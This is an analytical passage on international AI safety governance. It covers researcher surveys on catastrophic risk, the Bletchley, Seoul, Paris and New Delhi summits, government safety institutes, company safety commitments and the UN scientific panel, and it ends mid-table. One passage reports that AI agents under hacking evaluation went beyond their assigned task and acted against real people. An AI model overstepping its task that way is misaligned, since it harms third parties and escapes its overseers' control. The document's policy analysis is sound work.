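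An experiment in which people read five headlines and immediately answer a questionnaire cannot show how months of coverage affect them. It also cannot show effects on budgets or agendas, which individual readers do not set. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between effects on readers and effects on agendas, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible. US policy in 2023 only partly supports that argument, since Biden's executive order covered discrimination and fraud as well as frontier models. The Bletchley Park summit that November supports it better, because it concentrated on the risks of frontier AI.

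Campaigners have a different reason to doubt the extinction message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that it has not produced sustained public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in the message about their own lives. The study tested messages on 1,063 people and favours talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is correct, the extinction statement's signatories chose a message that could unite experts but was poorly suited to getting the public to act.

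### How divided the researchers were

Hundreds of prominent people signed the extinction statement, but other well-known researchers, such as Yann LeCun, dismissed it. These public positions could not show what the field as a whole thought. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, which since 2016 has questioned people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016.

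| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance of machines beating people at every task by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The expected date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the roughly sixteen months that included ChatGPT's release, but the median probability of disaster did not change. In 2023, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. More than half of all respondents saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality. Many respondents therefore took both sides' worries in the distraction dispute seriously.

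The famous 5 per cent estimate is also less reliable than it looks. One question in 2023 asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a median of 5 per cent across the 1,321 answers and a mean of 16.2 per cent, which was higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Other respondents estimated the probability of the same catastrophe happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. This narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording must have affected the answers, unless the two groups happened to differ.

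Wording affected the dates even more. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Neither year is a sound basis for policy, but the surveys do show that a large share of the field saw a serious risk. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

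That conclusion would fail if the people who answered were much more worried than those who did not. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in 2023. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions adopted the viewpoint of people who fear existential risk. Every sceptic who refuses for that reason raises the average level of worry among those who remain. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which suggests little bias by age or place of work but does not show what non-respondents thought. Self-selection can have a strong effect. Before a Harvard talk on AI risk began, the audience's average estimate on a similar question was 50.5 per cent.

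AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that a rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4 per cent, though it had about 50 per cent more respondents than AI Impacts' survey. According to Tech Brew (2025), O'Donovan's team concluded that researchers hold a wide range of views, "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", including some who lead AI companies. The low response rate makes the survey's percentages doubtful, but the complaint fits the spring of 2023, when the heads of three laboratories signed the extinction statement and one of them was the Senate's most prominent witness.

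Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned were also the least familiar with basic concepts in AI safety, though this could be partly because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them.

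In more recent studies, researchers are still divided, but over different questions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier laboratories. Many feared that progress would speed up out of public view, where the public could not debate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent.

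AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and summed up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Researchers' policy preferences cannot be inferred from these probabilities, since someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction might want a ban or only more research. More than half of the researchers in a survey with a direct question about policy favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This was three and a half years after the laboratories had ignored a request to pause for six months.

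## The summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 and 2024

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement and about six months after ChatGPT's release. His government had not been planning new AI laws, and its white paper in March had left the subject to existing regulators. In April it had allocated £100 million to a task force on large models. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed.

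On 12 June, Sunak told a London audience that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. By October he was arguing against rushing to regulate, saying that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. But he also thought the public should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". He wanted governments to test the models themselves, learn what the models could do, and decide about laws later.

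### Who was invited

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. About 150 representatives of governments, industry and academia attended, according to Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit*. Sunak invited China despite objections within his own party. A few campaigning and research groups had places, among them the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but ordinary residents did not. A minister later told the UK Parliament that the government had gathered views beforehand from "hundreds of UK stakeholders", who were people with a known interest in the subject.

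On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak that called the summit "a missed opportunity". The signatories included Britain's Trades Union Congress, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and Mozilla. They complained that the summit was a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks, while companies that built AI systems sought to shape the rules (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). Their examples of existing harm included losing a job because of an algorithm and being profiled unfairly for a loan. They wanted the communities most exposed to AI's harms to have an equal say.

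The complaint about the agenda repeated that summer's argument that focusing on catastrophic risks distracts from present harms, but few other international meetings dealt with the most capable models. The complaint about the guest list doesn't depend on which risks are worse, because warehouse workers and loan applicants would be among the victims of any catastrophe frontier AI caused. They have as much reason as anyone to want a say in how much risk is acceptable.

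### The Bletchley Declaration

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration begins with AI already in use in housing, employment, health and justice, and describes fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content as "critically important". It then turns to frontier AI and distinguishes deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". Even so, it was a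 large change from the 2016 White House report, which said that long-term fears should have little effect on policy.

The Bletchley Declaration is not binding. The governments "resolve" to cooperate, "encourage" companies to be open about their plans, and "affirm" that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Each country remains free to classify risks in its own way. The vague wording probably made it possible for both the United States and China to sign, and later meetings could build on their agreement.

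### Testing before release

A smaller group, without China, met on the second day to discuss testing. It consisted of ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They concluded in *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) that outsiders should evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities both before and after deployment. Each government would see that models developed in its own country were evaluated and, where it safely could, would share the results with countries where companies would deploy the models. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do its part.

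In such a test, evaluators ask the model for help with dangerous work, such as making a biological weapon, set it hacking exercises, and try to get around its safeguards. The statement did not require a company to hand over a model, give testers a minimum amount of time, or delay a release if the results were bad.

In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to open their systems to the British institute had not yet given it access before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access then improved. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June, and in August both Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with a new American counterpart. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In one set of 40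 cybersecurity exercises, o1 solved 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model. By the end of 2025 the British institute had evaluated more than 30 models.

The institutes published these results only after the models were released, four weeks later for the upgraded Claude and 13 days later for o1. Companies could fix faults before launch, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But people outside the companies and institutes could not use the findings to argue against a model's release.

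In 2026 the American government's consent also became necessary. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, describes officials deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without giving it to the British testers. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had left them out of its pre-release tests.

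Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from Britain until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By then Anthropic had already launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the models the request covered (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The administration reversed its position in October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, but that is the time between the two news reports, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 for at least two weeks before the first of them.

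The American request did not clearly breach the Bletchley arrangement, which made each government responsible for overseeing tests on models from its own country. This is a weakness of the arrangement because most frontier models come from American companies, so every other government depends on those companies and the American government to examine systems that its own citizens will use. A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain. The Labour party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but in November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to demand access.

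### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. The main result was that sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: nine from the United States (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two each from South Korea (Naver and Samsung) and the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). More joined later, including the chipmaker NVIDIA.

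The full text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses:

| Clause | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and check how close its models are |
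| III | To explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased model weights |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model at all |
| V | To keep improving its ability to carry out the first four clauses |
| VI | To assign people, responsibilities and resources to the work |
| VII | To report publicly on all this, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, and to tell trusted bodies such as its home government more |
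| VIII | To explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the company's compliance |

Each company also undertook to publish a safety framework, a document setting out its thresholds and procedures, by the next summit, in France.

Clause IV goes further than any of the voluntary White House commitments of 2023 because it covers development as well as release, and so reaches the risks of internal deployment. But the company chooses the threshold, tests the model, adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. If it sets the threshold high enough or is confident enough in its safeguards, it will never have to stop development or release. Home governments contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate".

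The opening paragraph also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they give reasons in public. This is sensible in a field that changes every few months, but it also means a company can weaken its framework without breaking its commitments.

Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to the British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. In the same release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the frameworks, once published, to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

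### Who met the deadline

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Readers can piece together the record of the original sixteen companies from the companies' own publications and from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

| Position when the Paris summit opened | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
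| Published one between Seoul and Paris | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published only a draft | xAI |
| Absent from METR's list, even in a later edition | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Several of the frameworks came out in the last ten days before the deadline, so it probably prompted companies to write them. Inflection had some excuse for missing it, since most of its staff had left for Microsoft two months before it signed. xAI's draft applied only to future models, and the company promised a final version within three months but took six. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and the companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

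Some companies have since followed their frameworks even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier model, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed the range of insiders its security had to guard against. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took three weeks to publish even a short account of its safety tests. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google said it was honouring.

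The promise to stop has weakened most. OpenAI added an exception for competitors' releases in April 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead, which could make the world less safe.

That argument is reasonable for a company acting alone. It should no longer have applied after the Seoul commitments, because all the main competitors had accepted the same condition at the same time. The two companies evidently did not trust the others to stop, and they had little reason to without an inspector or a penalty.

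### The institutes

Britain's institute became the model for others. Eleven governments and blocs, including Australia and the United States, backed cooperation on safety science in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. Several of these bodies use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. The British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its work depends on a large technical staff inside a government department.

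The British institute's American counterpart has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that this informal reporting could let politicians alter or suppress results, while others expect it to bring the centre more influence and money.

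The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy about particular tests can be justified, since a detailed report on a model's skill with pathogens might help an attacker. Secrecy about the rules of testing is harder to justify, because outsiders who don't know what a test required cannot tell how demanding it was.

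Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating for hacking skills had gone beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its work by October, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

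A check before public release may now come too late. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), the institute warned that risks were emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". It wanted to help companies agree on better practices for that stage, but did not ask for the power to require them. The participants at Bletchley had designed their arrangement around the release of models to customers. The Seoul commitments do cover development, but they rely on the companies to police it.

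### The scientific report

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a review of the evidence on advanced AI, led by Bengio. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, where governments agreed to support future editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts and an advisory panel from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. A second edition came out in February 2026. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel.

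The report covers malicious use, malfunctions such as loss of control, and wider effects on work, privacy and the concentration of power. It recommends no policies, which probably helps experts from rival countries work on the same text. Where the researchers disagree, as they do about loss of control, the report describes the disagreement.

The 2025 edition describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is strong may impose measures that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait, a new ability may appear suddenly and leave them no time to respond. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that the danger of waiting comes from sudden jumps in ability rather than from entrenched interests.

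The report is the most useful result of the two summits for public deliberation. Anyone can read it for free, and its contributors do not have to defend a product or a government's position. A citizens' assembly on AI could use it as a briefing, but a summary of the evidence cannot settle how much risk people should accept or who should decide.

### Negotiation or public deliberation

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* makes the case for judging the meetings by what they achieved. In that memo, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credit the small, informal format with securing promises from governments and companies. They argue that the meetings strengthened safety teams inside the companies and gave later rules, such as the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, something to build on. Some of them were judging work close to their own. One main co-author, Henry de Zoete,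 had advised Sunak on AI and now directs the British institute, and another worked at Google DeepMind. Still, the frameworks and the institutes exist, and sixteen competitors seem unlikely to have agreed to the same text in a crowded public hearing.

The memo also recommends two tracks for future summits, one for leading AI countries and companies to handle the governance of advanced AI, and another for a wider range of participants to discuss AI in the public interest. This plan would exclude the people with the least power over frontier AI from the discussion of its dangers. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* argues instead that government, academia and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds, because the risks fall on everyone.

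Bletchley and Seoul were negotiations among governments and firms, with some experts and campaigners present. Voters had not discussed what level of risk their ministers should accept, although elected governments can reasonably claim to speak for their citizens, and most international agreements begin this way. The ministers did not settle the level of risk either, and left the companies to set the thresholds. The summits did better on timing. They came after ChatGPT and GPT-4 but before the more capable models of the following years, at least some of which went through government tests that did not exist in 2022.

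The closest thing to public deliberation during the Bletchley summit was a panel of 11 members of the public, which had no formal place in the summit. Connected by Data, which had helped to organise the protest letter, recruited them to follow a week of fringe events in London, question the speakers and write recommendations. At Seoul, Clause VIII mentioned the public, but a company could comply with it by explaining that the public was not involved.

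## Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations, 2025 and 2026

France hosted the next summit after Seoul and dropped the word "safety" from the title. The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Bletchley had about 150 delegates, whereas France invited about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 people, including heads of government, chief executives, campaigners and artists, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. Safety was part of one of the summit's five themes, trust and security. The other four were the public interest, the future of work, innovation and global governance.

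### Paris

The organisers of the Paris summit asked for more outside advice than the British had. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* describes regular meetings of working groups and open calls for ideas on all five themes. In late 2024 the civic platform Make.org, the university Sciences Po and the think tank The Future Society ran an online consultation with more than 10,000 members of the public and about 200 organisations. Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul summit had a consultation on that scale. But participants mostly wrote and voted on their own, and the French government had no duty to act on the results.

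In the summit's biggest announcements, President Emmanuel Macron unveiled €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, recalls an opening address that dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks hastily booked hotels around the city, and discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* took place in a back room.

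Ó hÉigeartaigh belongs to the community that the Paris summit disappointed, and he admits that he misjudged how quickly politics had changed. But he also reports that delegates said little about the harms AI was already causing. Critics had feared in 2023 that talk of extinction would distract from those harms, but in Paris both subjects received less attention than investment.

The Paris summit's declaration called for AI that is "inclusive and sustainable". More than 60 countries endorsed it, including China, India and Brazil, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The United States and Britain refused. The article attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable", but the British government gave different reasons at the time. It said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little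 to address the harder questions of national security.

While the other government that stayed out wanted the declaration to say more about danger, the American position was nearly the opposite. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Many observers thought the language on inclusion had also put off the new administration. The Times of London reported that American officials had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations.

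Velasco and colleagues write that the host country has usually decided who takes part in each summit, and that the summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. Britain wanted to lead on safety. France wanted to attract investors, and the arrangements did not oblige it to continue the work begun at Bletchley.

### New Delhi

The India AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the first in the series to take place in the global South. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, records delegates from over 100 countries and more than 20 heads of state, along with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai of Google. The summit was also open to the general public. The Indian government announced pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for technology start-ups.

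This time the United States signed the summit's statement, the New Delhi Declaration. In early March, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) counted 89 countries and international organisations as signatories. By April, *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at more than 90 countries, including China.

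The declaration was easy to sign. It covers access to AI, national sovereignty, energy-efficient infrastructure and training, and IAPS found its language largely aspirational and familiar from earlier UN resolutions. The declaration doesn't mention frontier AI or its risks, and it includes no enforceable safety standards and no way to check whether governments keep their promises. The United States signed it without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit and encouraged other countries to build on American chips and models.

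AI companies also agreed, in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, to share anonymised information about how people use their systems and to improve testing in different languages and settings. IAPS calls this a retreat from the Seoul commitments, in which companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold.

The New Delhi commitments were a retreat, but they are relevant to safety. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili, and governments can't plan for job losses without data on what people use AI for. In *Building Momentum*, Partnership on AI welcomed the use of such data and promised to track whether companies and governments keep the commitments they have made at every summit since Bletchley. But the companies added nothing at New Delhi to help outsiders judge whether a particular model was safe to release.

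Some executives' remarks on stage were much more alarming than the official documents. Altman said early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away, and Hassabis thought AI might match human abilities within five years. Altman also revived OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The governments included none of this in their declaration.

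India gave civil society (campaign groups, charities, unions and similar organisations) more opportunity to take part than earlier hosts had. The government set up working groups and accredited events beforehand, and put civil society sessions on the main programme. Hickok and colleagues' organisations held a side event for more than 400 people. They nevertheless describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite these groups to speak but seldom let them help set the agenda or make decisions. Civil society could not attend at all on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were present.

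Hickok and colleagues describe the same pattern across the whole series of summits. Bletchley admitted only a few outside groups. Paris had a steering committee and working groups with outside members, but their influence varied and many participants had restricted access to the main summit. The organisers could count these people as participants without having to respond to what they said.

### The United Nations panel

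Membership in the United Nations forum does not depend on an invitation from the host. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting about its governance. The General Assembly set up both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lasts at most two days. The resolution, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reproduces in part, scheduled the first for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

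The UN chose the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*). The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members do not represent their governments or employers. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

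The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) called it the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, although Bengio was already leading the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN report is broader, with sections on culture, children, democracy, agriculture and the environment as well as security.

Three of its findings bear directly on what governments should discuss:

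- The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves a tenth for everyone else.
- The amount of software work that AI agents can do doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind.
- Governments face the "evidence dilemma" that the *International AI Safety Report* had described in 2025, since waiting for firm proof may mean acting too late.

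The first finding supports the position of countries that want access to AI, and the second supports that of people who want controls on the most capable systems. In the press release, Bengio said there was currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or when used maliciously.

The panel made no policy recommendations. CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has released its* (2026) explains that the panel's mandate is to assess the science, not to prescribe policy. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the co-chairs also thought that recommendations would politicise the evidence. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) make the more damaging criticism that the report seldom identifies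 which companies or governments are responsible for the harms it describes. The mandate does not fully excuse this omission, because a panel can name those responsible without recommending policy.

### Geneva, July 2026

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. Their summary counts more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) instead reports 2,200 people from over 100 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 4,200 from over 170. By any of these counts, far more governments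 took part than the 28 that signed at Bletchley.

Six months of consultation before the Dialogue produced more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. The organisers asked what the Dialogue should discuss, how it should work, which existing efforts it should build on and what it could add. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

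The American government sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Aneja and Gupta treat this as almost the same as not attending. Komaitis, who also wrote the DFRLab analysis, thought the United States and China were both "technically in the room" but unwilling to commit to anything collective (*The Internet Had a North Star*, 2026). The essay also quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS, who complained that some major frontier developers had stayed away.

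The co-chairs could not impose decisions, so they listed points on which they saw "emerging convergence". UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives four:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Large gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
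- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring countries together.

Hardly any government would dispute these points, which is probably why they are on the list. The 90 per cent rule at Asilomar in 2017 had a similar effect on that meeting's principles.

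The four points contain no red line, precautionary rule, test before release or duty on any company. They also don't settle whether safety or capacity should come first, the question that had divided the submissions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had named "red lines", like those Metzinger had sought for Europe, as one of his four priorities for the meeting, according to IISD. Panellists called for them too. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions asked the co-chairs to name specific candidates for a ban or a halt, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and systems that meaningfully help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The coalitions also wanted precaution to be the starting point for developing and deploying AI.

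Komaitis argues that the meeting avoided the subjects most likely to divide participants, such as mass surveillance, military uses and corporate power, and that these disputes would then move to forums with fewer participants and less public accountability. Some of these disputes had already moved. In June, the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies had discussed regulation over a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. That month, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, which Tanner and colleagues say had no Western members and few African ones.

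### More public or diluted

Supporters of the wider meetings argue that people and governments who will live with AI should help decide what happens to it, even if their countries do not build it. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several experts saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to influence AI governance. Those governments had good reason to raise the issue of access, because if two countries own nine-tenths of the largest machines, a government in Africa may consider exclusion from the technology a more immediate threat than losing control of it. DFRLab praised New Delhi for this reason, as a corrective to debates about existential risk and corporate competition.

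Others thought the wider agenda made agreement on dangerous systems less likely. Before New Delhi, an expert comment from Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, predicted that the summit would be "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" for a meaningful agreement, and recommended working out solutions in smaller groups first. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already advised India not to combine extreme risks, economic growth and social harms in one meeting, because the result would be confused and weak. He wanted a separate process for the most advanced models, partly because he thought the United States might accept a process that narrow.

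The documents match these predictions. Nothing from Paris, New Delhi or Geneva is as specific as the Seoul commitments about when a company should stop. But wider participation was probably not the main cause. The subject had already changed at Paris, where the host was looking for investors and the US government wanted existential risk left out. In the UN's consultation, governments put capacity first, while the outsiders mostly asked for safety. If the outsiders had set the agenda in Geneva, the meeting might well have spent more time on safety.

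That inference is limited because the respondents chose themselves, most participants represented organisations, and "safety" could mean either protecting children from chatbots or preventing the loss of control over an AI system. A residents' forum, the Citizens' Track on AI Governance, met after the Dialogue had ended.

In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues, including Bengio, who jointly leads the UN's panel, published an update to their Oxford memo on the summits. They found that the series had grown in size and global reach but still relied on informal structures, agendas set by each host, and an ad hoc secretariat, which limited its long-term effect on policy. They recommended a permanent secretariat, coordinated agendas and extra technical meetings. They also again proposed two tracks, with a smaller forum alongside the large ones, so that wider public engagement would not come at the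 expense of work on frontier AI.

Hickok and colleagues had made much the same diagnosis in April from the campaigners' side. They complained that the series had no central secretariat, no transparent way of choosing hosts and no system for tracking promises, so outside groups had to start again with every host. But they wanted a different remedy, "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, because in their experience officials ignored whatever happened in a separate room.

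The two proposals could be compatible if the smaller group had to publish its questions in advance and respond to the larger group's conclusions. In their original memo, Velasco and colleagues instead suggested that the most advanced AI nations decide which other countries to admit, which would leave all other countries dependent on those nations' goodwill.

### Meetings and model releases

Companies released major models just before or after every summit.

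| Summit | Dates | A major release before | A major release during or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November 2023 |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 |
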